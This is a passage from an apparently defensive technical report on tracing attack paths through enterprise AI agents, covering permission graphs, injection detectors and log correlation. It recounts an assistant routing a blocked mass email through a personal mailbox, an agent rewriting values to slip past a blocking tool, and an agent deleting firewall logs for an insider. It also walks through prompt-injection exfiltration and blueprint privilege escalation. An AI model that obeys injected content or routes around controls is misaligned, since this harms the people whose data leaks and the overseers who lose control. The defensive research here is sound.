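Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms in a public collection. An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the best detector's rates, a scan of that collection would catch about 146 of the malicious skills and flag about 6,200 harmless ones, so roughly one in 43 flagged skills would be malicious.

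Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always improve it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a small language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. The choice of model can matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues changed the model behind one detector, its score on the same dataset rose from 0.16 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

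Scanners of MCP servers have a similar problem. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that applied fixed rules to the list of tools each server advertised. The scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and had a false-positive rate of 16.3%, so a warning was essentially no evidence of tampering. It missed injections with unfamiliar wording, and it couldn't detect changes to a server's internal logic because the advertised list stayed the same.

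### Agents and changes that a scan misses

An agent that nobody has registered may not appear in the inventory. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview feature that looks for unapproved agents in the cloud and on employees' computers. For agents on computers, the inventory can show which MCP servers they use and whether they approve their own actions. This helps with machines the company manages, but an employee could still connect a work account to an agent running elsewhere.

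Scans can also miss temporary changes. Suppose the builder turns off the helpdesk agent's authentication on Monday and restores it on Wednesday. On Friday, a query of the latest snapshot finds nothing wrong, although an attacker could have used the agent on Tuesday. An older snapshot might reveal the change if the scanner took it while authentication was off and the company kept it. Conversely, Microsoft warns that a repaired path may stay on Defender's list for up to 24 hours.

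Even a perfect record of settings wouldn't show whether an attacker used them. The rule for dormant agents comes closest, because it depends on recent activity, but it only shows whether people use an agent.

### Ranking findings by path

Security teams usually have more findings than they can fix, and vendors argue that teams should start with those on a path to something valuable. Microsoft makes this argument for Defender, which also looks for choke points, where several paths meet. If five paths pass through one overprivileged account, reducing that account's access could break all five. Microsoft distinguishes fixes that break a path from those that only make an attack harder.

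Tenable, another security vendor, similarly argues that a reachable machine with a severe flaw is an attack path only if the other conditions in the chain are met, starting with whether the machine is running. One version of its tool can't confirm whether the machine is running or whether any program is listening for connections, so it reports only candidate paths. Tenable's *Map AI-Driven Attack Paths in AWS and Azure* applies path searches to AI systems, including routes from the internet to AI services and accounts that can alter training data.

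The reasoning is sound, and the calculation for shared steps in an attack graph supports fixing choke points first, but Microsoft gives no figures on repairs to support the feature. Testing it would require comparing similar security teams, some ranking by path and others by the severity of single findings, and measuring how quickly each closed routes that testers had independently confirmed. Counting the paths removed from Microsoft's own list would be weaker evidence, because the same software determines what counts as a path.

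Ranking findings by path also makes omissions in the graph more serious. The helpdesk agent's unrestricted email tool is an urgent problem if the graph connects the builder's account to the customer database, but it could end up near the bottom of the list if that connection is missing.

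## Evidence from identities and permissions

The link between the builder's account and the customer database comes from the permission graph, which software builds from a company's records of accounts, groups and roles.

### Building and searching the graph

A collector program reads every account, group and role from the directory, the company's central list of accounts. It also reads from the cloud platform who holds which role on which resource. Each assignment becomes an edge in a graph, pointing in the direction an attacker would move. The older documentation for BloodHound, a widely used tool of this kind, gives the example of a user named David McGuire, who belongs to the Domain Admins group. The edge runs from McGuire to the group because anyone who controls McGuire's account has the group's privileges. A search can follow edges forward from a stolen account to everything it can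 reach, or backward from a database to everyone who can reach it.

Early attack graphs mostly chained software flaws, but an intruder with a stolen password may not need a flaw. Heat-ray, a 2009 Microsoft research system, applied attack graphs to this problem. An intruder on one machine can use the accounts logged in there to enter other machines and pick up more accounts. Heat-ray looked for permission changes that would limit this spread. BloodHound followed in 2016 and searched for similar chains in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks.

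SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, has since extended the commercial version to other systems, including the login service Okta, the code host GitHub and, in beta, Amazon's cloud. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026) gives an example from Amazon's cloud. An account that automates software releases in a development environment has no access to production. However, it can edit a function that runs under a more powerful role, and that role can take on another role that has access to production. A reviewer who read the policies one at a time could reasonably approve them all.

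### Whose permissions an agent uses

A search like this assumes that a request is limited by the permissions of the account making it. Whether that is true for an agent depends on how the agent logs in to other systems.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions decide | Account the log names | What a hostile ticket could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of the user | The agent's and the user's, where they overlap | Both | Records that the employee using the agent may see |
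| Builder's stored credentials | The builder's | Probably only the builder's | Anything the agent's tools can get as the builder |
| Agent's own account | The agent's | The agent's | Anything the agent's account may read |

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents identities in its cloud directory, supports on-behalf-of access. Graeber explains in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that with this access, an agent can do only what both its own permissions and the user's roles allow. If the helpdesk agent may read all customer records but the employee using it may read only European ones, the agent can read only those. Graeber staged a case in which an agent emailed a suspicious invoice on a user's behalf. The mail log named both the agent and the user, so an investigator could tell that the user had not sent the email alone.

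*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that agents' actions often cannot be distinguished from their users'. It recommends on-behalf-of access that keeps the agent identifiable.

An agent that uses stored credentials logs in to connected services as its builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio allows both maker and end-user credentials by default. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* (2026) found that the platform often preselects the maker's credentials when someone sets up a tool. BeyondTrust gives the example of a Slack bot that answers questions about a company's Jira project tickets. If guest contractors can use the bot, they get indirect access to Jira through the maker's credentials. Jira would record the login as the maker's, so its own log would probably not show that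 a contractor was involved.

Administrators can forbid stored credentials, but Microsoft warns that agents running on a schedule or in the background will then fail because nobody is there to sign in. A helpdesk agent that answers tickets overnight would have this problem, since the customer who wrote the ticket has no company account and the support staff are asleep.

An agent with its own account can work unattended without using anyone else's access, but it can look like ordinary software in the log. In a May 2026 test, while Entra Agent ID was in preview, Graeber had an agent add a password to an object it should not have controlled. The audit record gave the agent's name but labelled it "notAgentic". Microsoft tells administrators to use these labels to find agent activity, so a search that followed this advice would have missed the event.

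The three arrangements change how much an attacker gets if the agent obeys a hostile ticket, but none of them stops the agent from obeying it. Giving the helpdesk agent an account that can read only the customer table would keep the attacker out of the builder's payroll folder but leave the customer records exposed.

### The "acts as" edge

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced a preview extension that adds Microsoft's agents to BloodHound's graph. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an edge called AZAgent_ActsAs, which connects an agent to the identity it acts as. If an employee is allowed to use an agent that acts as its maker, and the maker can reach sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the graph shows a path from the employee to those resources, regardless of the employee's own Azure permissions.

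Suppose the company built its helpdesk agent in Copilot Studio, offers it to customers as a public chat page, and keeps the customer database in Azure. The path would have three edges:

1. Anyone with the link can use the agent without logging in.
2. The agent acts as the builder.
3. The builder's role allows access to the customer database.

Shamir calls a publicly accessible agent that uses its builder's credentials an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". One team may review the public access and another the credentials, so neither may notice that the agent connects them.

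The graph is less complete for the original helpdesk agent, which reads tickets from a queue, because the relationships Shamir lists include who may use an agent but not who can write the content it reads. The extension could therefore supply the edges from the agent to the builder and from the builder to the database, but the edge from the outsider to the agent would have to come from the configuration.

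The "acts as" edge can overstate the danger, as did the overly broad logic rule under which an outsider could reach the builder's payroll folder. The extension also records which connections each agent uses, so an analyst can check whether any of them leads to the database before treating the path as possible.

People who can edit an agent may be more dangerous than people who can only use it. A co-author can change the helpdesk agent's instructions or add a tool while the agent continues to act under the builder's identity. The co-author doesn't need a hostile ticket, because the new instructions reach the model with the operator's authority.

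An agent can also hand work to an automated workflow that has its own credentials. In Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow product, one flow can start another. Suppose the helpdesk agent sends a refund request to a flow, which passes it to a second flow that issues refunds through a finance manager's stored connection. The payment system checks the finance manager's permissions and may never receive the identity of the person who asked for the refund. Reviewing the permissions of the helpdesk agent and its builder would not reveal this access, since neither has permission to issue refunds.

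### One blueprint, many agents

Agent identities in Entra come from blueprints, templates that can each produce many agents. An agent identity has no password or key of its own, according to Microsoft. The blueprint uses its credential to get a temporary token for one of its agents, and the agent exchanges that token for access to a particular service. Anyone who controls the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any of its agents.

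Compass Security (2026) tested who could gain that control. In about 460 tests of different roles, ownership relationships and permissions, 60 attempts to change something succeeded. A blueprint's owner could perform every action tested on the blueprint, including adding a new password. Sponsors, the people Entra lists as responsible for an agent, could do almost nothing except add more sponsors. Only ownership therefore creates an attack edge, although the two relationships may look alike in a list of responsible people.

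Compass Security then staged an attack starting from an owner's account:

1. The owner's account added a password to the blueprint.
2. The tester used this password to log in as one of the blueprint's agents.
3. The agent had permission to assign directory roles, and the tester used it to make the owner a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory.

Microsoft doesn't let an agent hold that role, but in this test an agent could still give it to a human. The attack depends on the agent having an unusually dangerous permission. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, and Microsoft blocked 97 of them but allowed the one used in the attack.

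A collector can easily miss permissions that an agent inherits from its blueprint. An agent inherits a permission if the blueprint allows inheritance and an administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint's local representative in the company's directory. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own record, so a collector that reads only that record could conclude that the agent has no access when the agent can read every group in the company.

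The controlling credential may also be outside the company. When a software vendor supplies a blueprint, the vendor keeps the blueprint's credential, and anyone who steals it can create new agents in the customer's directory. These agents can inherit any permissions the customer has approved as inheritable. A graph of the customer's existing agents would not include an agent the attacker had yet to create.

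Giving the helpdesk agent its own identity limits what an attacker can reach through a ticket, but may create another attack path through the agent's blueprint. If the helpdesk agent and a payroll agent share a blueprint but have separate permissions, an attacker who submits a hostile ticket can reach only customer records, while one who takes over the blueprint owner's account can also reach payroll. Separate blueprints with different owners would remove that connection.

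### Missing edges and false ones

SpecterOps leaves an edge out if it can't collect and validate the relationship reliably. It adds the "acts as" edge only after confirming that an agent uses credentials in a way that doesn't depend on the user's own access. Shamir lists several relationships that the extension does not yet create:

- the sharing of connections between people
- the access that a connection gives to an identity
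- permission to run a flow without editing it
- several relationships involving data in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents

Because of these gaps, the graph in the refund example may show the helpdesk agent, both flows and the connection they use, but no edge from the connection to the finance manager's account. An analyst who knew about the gap could look up the account by hand, but otherwise might conclude that the attack path ends at the connection.

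Shamir defends this caution by arguing that "an attack graph is useful only when its edges have defensible semantics". A false edge can waste a security team's time or lead it to remove access that someone needs. But the longer a path is, the more likely it is to be missing an edge. If a graph contained 90% of the real edges and the omissions were random, a path of four edges would appear intact 66% of the time and a path of eight edges only 43%. Real omissions aren't random. If the collector can't retrieve the list of who may run a flow, the graph omits every path that depends on that permission.

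Guessing from documentation or from similar products can produce both kinds of error. Entra's Application Administrator role manages ordinary applications, so someone might assume that it also controls agent blueprints, but Compass Security found that it did not. Microsoft documented the Agent ID Administrator role as covering only agent-related objects, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reported that an account with this role could take over other service principals, the accounts that software uses. A graph built from the documentation would have missed that edge.

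Some agents have no identity to include in the graph. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio stores a connected subagent, which does tasks the main agent gives it, as part of the main agent's configuration. The subagent has no account in Entra. A maker can add a subagent to an agent that another team built, and that team may be unable to read the subagent's instructions with its usual permissions.

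One compromise would be to keep uncertain edges but mark them, so that a search could include or exclude them. A team deciding what to repair first could use only the confirmed edges. An investigator asking whether a theft was possible should probably include the uncertain ones, because a false lead takes some time to check, while a missing edge could end the investigation too early. Shamir gives no figures for how often the extension's edges are false or missing, so users can't tell how many real edges they miss when it leaves out uncertain ones.

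### Authority and content

Even a complete permission graph would not include the hostile ticket in the helpdesk example. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, distinguishes a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. In the example, the delegation graph connects the builder to the agent and the agent to the database, while the provenance graph connects the stranger's ticket to the model's context, then to the database query and the outgoing email.

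Both graphs are relevant when the agent calls a tool. The delegation graph can show that the agent may send email, and the provenance graph can show that the recipient's address came from the text of a ticket. A check that used both could block the message, even though the agent has permission to send it. The ticket queue belongs in both graphs, since the agent needs permission to read it and an attacker can write to it.

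Content can legitimately influence an action without authorising it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up a report's recipient in a trusted directory. The directory can supply the address without authorising the assistant to send that person additional documents. A helpdesk agent has to use the contents of tickets, so a rule that barred untrusted text from affecting its actions would make it useless.

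Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that existing access tokens can list every party in a delegation chain, from the user through one agent to the next, without reducing what each can do. These tokens also don't stop an agent from combining two permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider. Muruaga built a system that narrows permissions at each handover and blocks forbidden combinations.

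To test the system separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run, as if the model had obeyed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the system cut the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. The helpdesk would have particular difficulty with this approach because its agent has to both read customer records and email outsiders. It would need a check on the recipient, and Muruaga's system leaves other tools to check the values in individual calls.

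Permissions can't show whether a model will follow hostile instructions. Pluto Security put hostile text into several kinds of content that a Copilot Studio agent read. When the text looked like an instruction, the agent recognised the attack and warned the user. When Pluto Security reworded the same request to sound like a product description, the agent put the attacker's link in its answer without a warning, although a permission graph would have been identical in both cases.

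### Permissions that change over time

A permission graph usually shows access at one moment. An account that can only read data on Monday may be able to change everything on Tuesday, when an automated job gives it more access for a software release. BloodHound partly accounts for such changes by separating active roles from roles that an account is eligible to activate, as SpecterOps' *AZHasRole* explains. That helps when the directory records the eligibility in advance, but an automated job may assign the role directly and remove it later.

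Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, looked for such changes in about 100 snapshots of one large organisation's Azure directory, taken over roughly a year. The snapshots covered 31,000 non-human identities, meaning accounts used by software. Parisel did not separate AI agents from the other accounts. Accounts were grouped together if they had the same roles at the same level, such as a whole subscription or a smaller set of resources. Parisel then drew an arrow from one set of permissions to another whenever at least one account in a related group moved from the first set to the second between snapshots.

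The study looked for loops in these arrows. For example, an account might go from Reader to Owner, then to Contributor, and then back to Reader. Parisel calls this loop a ratchet because at least one change, here the jump from Reader to Owner, has no direct reverse. A risk score based on a snapshot of the account as a Reader would be low, but Parisel would score it as an Owner, the highest level in the loop. For an attack path, the highest level matters more than the route back because an attacker who controls the account can wait for the next promotion. Parisel's score may be too high for some accounts, since a loop can include changes that only other accounts in the group made.

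Most groups showed no such changes. The largest group that did change had about 1,200 accounts, and 132 of them showed a ratchet in at least three of 21 observation periods of different lengths. The strongest patterns appeared in 18 of the 21. All the periods end at the same snapshot, so each longer one contains the shorter ones, although Parisel calls them independent. A ratchet found in 18 of them is therefore weaker evidence than one found in 18 separate periods.

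Parisel also tested whether a short observation period could identify the accounts with lasting ratchets. The method raised no false alarms at two of the three settings, and six at the third, alongside 93 correct identifications. The paper's conclusion mentions only the result of zero false alarms. The method also missed between 19% and 29% of the lasting ratchets in that group. Because the short period was part of the data that defined a lasting ratchet, the test measured consistency more than prediction, and Parisel accepts that performance on new data could be worse.

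The study gives good reason to keep old permission snapshots, but it doesn't show that accounts with ratchets are more likely to be involved in attacks. Parisel says the study assumes that ratchets matter for security. The snapshots were more than three days apart on average, so they could easily miss a promotion that lasted an afternoon. Change logs can fill some of these gaps, but not reliably for agents. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative changes that Microsoft's documentation said it recorded.

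Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain after access to its source is removed, and that a delegated agent may continue after the main agent has changed its plan. If the company removes the builder's access to the customer database on Wednesday, a permission graph built afterward will not show the path. But the helpdesk agent may still have Tuesday's customer records in its memory, and it can still send email.

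## Evidence from runtime records

Only a record of the helpdesk agent's actions can show whether it sent those customer records to anyone, and that record is usually spread across several logs.

### What each log would show

The table covers the night when the agent read 12,000 customer records and emailed an attachment to an outside address.

| Layer | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
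| Prompts and model outputs | The ticket's text, the model's stated reasoning and the action it chose | Whether the query and the email succeeded |
| Tool calls | The query, the recipient's address and what each tool returned | Why the model chose them, and anything that happened after a tool returned |
| Operating-system events | Programs, files and network connections on the agent's machine | Which ticket the agent was working on, and activity inside the database |
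| Identity-provider sign-ins | The builder's account gaining access to the database | Whether the builder or the agent was using the account, and what they read |
| Database and mail server logs | The builder's account reading 12,000 rows, and a message leaving the company | The ticket, and probably the agent |

Some of these logs may not exist. If the agent reused access it had obtained earlier, there may be no sign-in that night. If it runs inside a vendor's platform, such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365, the company can't collect operating-system events from the vendor's machines. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) points out that such agents also bypass any gateway the company uses to inspect AI traffic.

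The article describes an employee who asked an AI assistant to start a mass email. The company's system rejected the request because there were too many recipients. The assistant offered to use the employee's personal mailbox instead, and the employee agreed. The company's mail log would presumably show the rejection but none of the messages sent from the personal mailbox.

### Rules, baselines and provenance

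A runtime anomaly in these logs may be a rule violation, such as a second customer lookup for one ticket, or a statistical anomaly, such as an unusually large query. Software can also look for provenance links, which show where data came from. For example, the address on an email may also appear in a ticket.

The bulk read breaks a rule only if someone has written a rule against it, and it is a statistical anomaly only if earlier nights provide a baseline. The provenance link isn't suspicious by itself, because the agent takes most customers' addresses from their tickets. An attacker who stole one record per ticket wouldn't break the rule and might also match the baseline.

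*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared a rule-based check with detectors that had learned normal behaviour. For the rule-based check, a language model read each user's request and the list of available tools, then wrote a plan of what the task should need. Ordinary code flagged any call outside the plan. With each detector set to flag 5% of harmless events, the plan check caught 76% of the calls that an injection had caused, while the learned detectors caught between 7% and 12%.

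But when another person took over the session, the plan check did no better than chance, because the intruder's own requests determined the plan. The best behavioural detector caught 24%. Shavit assembled these sessions from short benchmark tasks, so real users might be easier or harder to tell apart.

Strict rules also raise many false alarms. The strictest version of the plan check cut the attack success rate from 46% to 3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. These figures come from logs of a 2024 model. In a live trial, the newer GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injections. However, a model that follows 14% of injections on average would still get that result about one time in twenty.

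### Agent-Sentry: where a value came from

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system, first released in March, that builds a provenance graph of the values an agent passes to its tools. Each value may come from the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contact list, or an untrusted source such as an incoming email. Before the agent takes an action, Agent-Sentry checks it in up to three stages:

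1. A classifier trained on past runs uses 17 features of the graph and the call to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upward.
2. If the probability is in between, a second check allows values that are familiar from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request.

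In one test, a user asked an agent to delete a calendar event, and the agent encountered an injected instruction to email a woman named Lily. Other users had good reasons to email her, so a list of permitted addresses would have either allowed this attack or blocked their messages. Agent-Sentry blocked the email because the address came from untrusted content and the user had not asked for an email.

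The main test used 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of the harmless runs. It added 0.073 seconds per run on average, because only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. With a carefully tuned prompt, the language model alone did about as well, blocking 95.4% of attacks and stopping 2.0% of harmless runs, but it took 2.4 seconds per run. The graph therefore mainly saved time and reduced reliance on a model that an attacker might fool.

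Agent-Sentry did much worse on tasks unlike its training data. On the original tasks from two public benchmarks, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but also stopped 35.6% of harmless runs. Many of these tasks were requests such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the agent takes the account number from an untrusted file. In the graph, this looks much like an injection.

Agent-Sentry had its highest false-alarm rates on the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often depends on untrusted content. With the shopping agent, it missed 9.7% of attacks and stopped 6.3% of harmless runs. The helpdesk agent would have a similar problem, because the tickets that give it its tasks are also untrusted text.

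Agent-Sentry adds instructions asking the agent's own model to report the source of each value, and removes the answers before the tool runs. A model under an attacker's influence could give a false source, so Agent-Sentry checks, for example, whether a value attributed to the user also appears in an untrusted email. Sequeira and Iqbal accept that such checks only reduce reliance on the model's output. An investigator should confirm a reported source in another log before treating it as fact.

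### AGATE: harmful combinations of ordinary steps

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) looks for attacks in which each step is legitimate but the combination is harmful. In the paper's example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record. Reading files and updating DNS records are both routine, but the value is really a server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it.

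AGATE runs in the software that passes the model's tool calls to the tools, and it makes its decisions without a language model. It checks whether anyone authorised the action and where the data in it came from. Authority must come from the operator's settings or a real approval, so a document claiming that the boss has approved something doesn't count. An approval covers only the exact values approved, and by default it lasts 30 minutes or three uses.

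AGATE traces data by storing fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text an agent reads, then looking for the same pieces in material about to cross a protected boundary. This lets it detect copying without relying on the model to identify its sources. In the helpdesk example, it could match the attachment to the customer records. It could also match a legitimate reply that quotes a customer's own record, so the company would need a policy that distinguishes the two.

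This problem appeared in the tests, where six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios had at least one denial. Five of the eight denials came from legitimate reuse of text. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The AGATE paper reports no overall detection rate. Its 153 records of attack attempts mainly show how agents behave without AGATE. In a separate test of 12 business scenarios with AGATE running, the tool call the researchers were looking for occurred in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record events, and in two on a platform where it could block them. The platforms differed in other ways, so blocking may not explain the whole gap.

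One of those two calls was part of the legitimate task. In the other case, AGATE blocked a request to permanently delete emails from a simulated mailbox, but the agent rewrote the values and a later request got through. Translation or summarising could defeat the text matching in the same way.

There is also little evidence on performance overhead. AGATE rebuilt its graph from 5,033 stored events in 0.24 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how much AGATE slows an agent down.

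### AgentTracer: working back from the damage

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is for use after someone has found a harmful action in the logs. In its example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains hidden instructions to register an attacker's access key and later clear the agent's memory. The agent follows them while carrying on with the user's task. An auditor who notices the cleared memory needs to find the key, but registering the key and clearing the memory share no data.

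AgentTracer works backward as follows:

1. It finds the harmful action in the log and selects the entries between that action and the nearest earlier user request.
2. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning to work out what information led to each tool call, and AgentTracer links the calls accordingly.
3. It compares each call's action, target and conditions with what the request allowed.
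4. It follows the unauthorised calls back from the harmful action. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, it reports that content as the source of an injection.

The main test mixed 600 logs of successful attacks with five months of ordinary activity (1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls). AgentTracer identified 97.3% of the attacks as injections, and in 94.2% of them it found the log line where the hostile text entered. In a smaller comparison, it found the right line in 94 of 100 attacks, while seven other methods, including Agent-BOM, found between 40 and 76.

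On harmless runs, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as unauthorised. This test left out the final tracing step, so it doesn't show how often AgentTracer would mistake an accident for an injection. The paper reports time and token use only in relative terms. Having a language model analyse the full history took 31% more time than AgentTracer and used 51% more tokens, the units of text that models process.

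Because AgentTracer stops at the nearest request, it could miss the origin of an instruction that entered the agent's memory in one session and took effect in a later one. Yao and colleagues tried 45 attacks that spanned sessions and found the right entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

### Sequence and cause

If a ticket arrives at 2:00 and the agent queries the database at 2:01, that ticket, another ticket or a scheduled task could have caused the query. Agents often alternate between tasks, so neighbouring log entries may be unrelated. When Yao and colleagues linked each tool call simply to the next one, AgentTracer's accuracy in finding the injected text fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls it recovered fell from 90% to 59%.

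An investigator could test whether the suspect text caused the bulk query by running the agent again with and without it. The model version, instructions, memory and other content should stay the same, and simulated tools should replace the real ones so that no data leaves the company again. If the agent makes the query only when the text is present, the text probably caused it.

One run of each kind isn't enough, because a model's response can vary between runs. Suppose the agent would make the query in 30% of runs with or without the text. A single run without the text would have a 70% chance of containing no query, which would wrongly suggest that the ticket caused the query. The chance of seeing no query in 20 such runs is less than 0.1%.

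Yao and colleagues warn that removing legitimate text can also prevent the harmful action. For example, the agent may be unable to write the query without a description of the customer table, but that description isn't an attack. If two tickets contain the same hostile instruction, the harmful action may still happen after either one is removed, because the other remains. If the vendor has since withdrawn the model, the investigator can only test a different one.

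The "replays" in the Agent-Sentry and AGATE papers feed recorded events through the security software again. The agent makes no new decisions, so these are not tests of this kind.

### Authorised or induced

Like the bulk read, a file deletion could look the same in the log whether an administrator asked for it, a web page induced it or the model misunderstood its task.

An agent's action may be illegitimate even if an employee requested it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, describes an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. To judge the deletion, an investigator would need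 to know who made the request, what that person was entitled to ask for, and what else the agent had read.

The model's stated reasoning can help, but it isn't decisive. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what led to the action. AgentTracer checks that the tool call described in the reasoning took place, but this doesn't confirm the reason given. In the helpdesk example, the model might write that it needed all the records because the customer had requested a full export, and the attacker could have put that explanation in the ticket. The statement would help an investigator find the ticket, but the matching email address would be stronger evidence.

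### Gaps in the logs

Security software often monitors an agent through a tool hook, code that runs when the agent calls a tool or receives its result. The hook may miss effects that occur later. In a test on the OpenClaw agent, Zhang and colleagues found an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after the tool finished, and AGATE's records contained no matching event. A helpdesk tool that schedules an export could cause the same problem by reporting success before any data moves.

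A tool can also start a program that changes files or sends data without any further tool calls. Operating-system logs may record that activity, but an investigator would then have to connect it to the tool call that started the program.

Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE recorded 334 of 376 expected steps on one platform and 328 of 376 on the other, a little under 90% on each. Some steps were missing because AGATE had limited visibility, while others never happened because a policy blocked them. In all 63 scenarios on both platforms, AGATE could rebuild the same graph from its stored events. This shows that the storage was consistent, but an event that AGATE never recorded would be missing from both the original graph and the rebuilt one.

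### What official guidance asks organisations to log

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The six agencies behind it come from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They ask organisations to keep comprehensive logs, including:

- user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions
- tool results in a form people can read, and the information each tool retrieved
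- exchanges between agents, in a unified log
- changes to identities and privileges

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. These measures would have stopped the update agent from deleting the firewall logs when an insider told it to.

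The agencies warn that agent logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful evidence hard to find. They recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps critical information, but they don't say how long to keep it. A company that discovers a theft months later may no longer have the ticket or the model's output.

Connectors can create another gap in runtime records. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide to the connector standard, refers readers to the joint guidance for broader advice on agents. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the NSA lists limited audit logging among its concerns about MCP. A company that follows the joint guidance may therefore need to add its own logging to its MCP servers.

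The joint guidance doesn't recommend a shared identifier to connect entries in different logs. Without one, an analyst investigating the helpdesk theft would have to match the ticket, the query and the email by their times, accounts and contents, and on a busy night several tickets could fit.

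## How the three kinds of evidence are joined into one path

A join key is an identifier, such as a session or trace number, that appears in records from different sources. If the configuration scan, the permission graph and the logs share no join key, software has to infer whether two records describe the same agent or event.

### From separate records to one path

The procedure has five stages:

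1. Normalise the records, so that times, accounts and actions have the same format whichever system produced them.
2. Decide which names refer to the same agent, account or resource.
3. Match records on join keys where they exist, and on time, account and content where they don't.
4. Attach each event to the edge it used in the graph of settings and permissions.
5. Search backward from a suspicious event for its source, then forward from that source for its other effects.

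Suppose the company has these records from the night of the helpdesk agent's bulk read:

| Source | Time | Agent or account | Identifier | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | 2:00:40 | Helpdesk Agent | Run 731 | Read ticket 5582 |
| Agent platform | 2:01:05 | Helpdesk Agent | Run 731 | Called the customer lookup tool |
| Database | 2:01:06 | jlee | Session 90 | Returned 12,000 rows |
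| Agent platform | 2:03:10 | Helpdesk Agent | Run 731 | Called the email tool |
| Mail server | 2:03:12 | J. Lee | Message 4417 | Sent an attachment to an outside address |

These times are already in one time zone. In the original files, the database might use universal time and the mail server local time, which could make the email appear to come hours before the query. The company directory shows that "jlee" and "J. Lee" are the same person, the agent's builder, and the agent's configuration shows that it runs under that person's account.

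The run number connects the three platform records. No identifier connects the lookup to database session 90, so the software must rely on the account and the one-second gap. A false match is more likely if the account is busy or the time window is wide. If the account makes 30 unrelated queries an hour at random times, a window of ten seconds either side of the tool call will contain at least one about 15% of the time. A window of five minutes either side will contain five on average. But a narrow window will miss the true match if the two systems' clocks differ by more than the window allows.

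The software can now attach the events to edges. The ticket goes on the edge from the queue to the agent, the query on the edge from the builder's account to the customer database, and the email on the edge from the agent to outside addresses. A backward search from the email leads through run 731 to ticket 5582 and the outsider who filed it. A forward search from the ticket finds the query and the email, and might also find a note that the agent saved to its memory. If the company deleted the ticket and missed the note, the attacker's instructions could still affect later runs.

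The joined records establish the order of events. To confirm the path, an investigator would still need the ticket's text and the attachment.

### Joining alerts before agents

Researchers began combining intrusion alerts long before companies had AI agents. Valdes and Skinner's *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001) grouped alerts by similarity in features such as network address, time and type of attack. Ning, Cui and Reeves, in *Constructing Attack Scenarios through Correlation of Intrusion Alerts* (2002), applied the logic of an attack graph to events, linking two alerts if the first attack could create a condition that the second needed. One missed alert could split the reconstructed attack in two, because no recorded alert would supply the condition for the next step.

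King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003) traced attacks through logged operating-system events. Their system started from a suspicious file or program and worked backward through the files and programs that could have influenced it until it reached the likely point of entry. Tools for agents use the same kind of search, but they also have to follow text through a model's context, which operating-system logs don't record.

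### Permitted edges and used edges

An edge may come from a permission, an event or both, and the combination affects what an analyst can conclude from it.

| | Events show use | No events show use |
|---|---|---|
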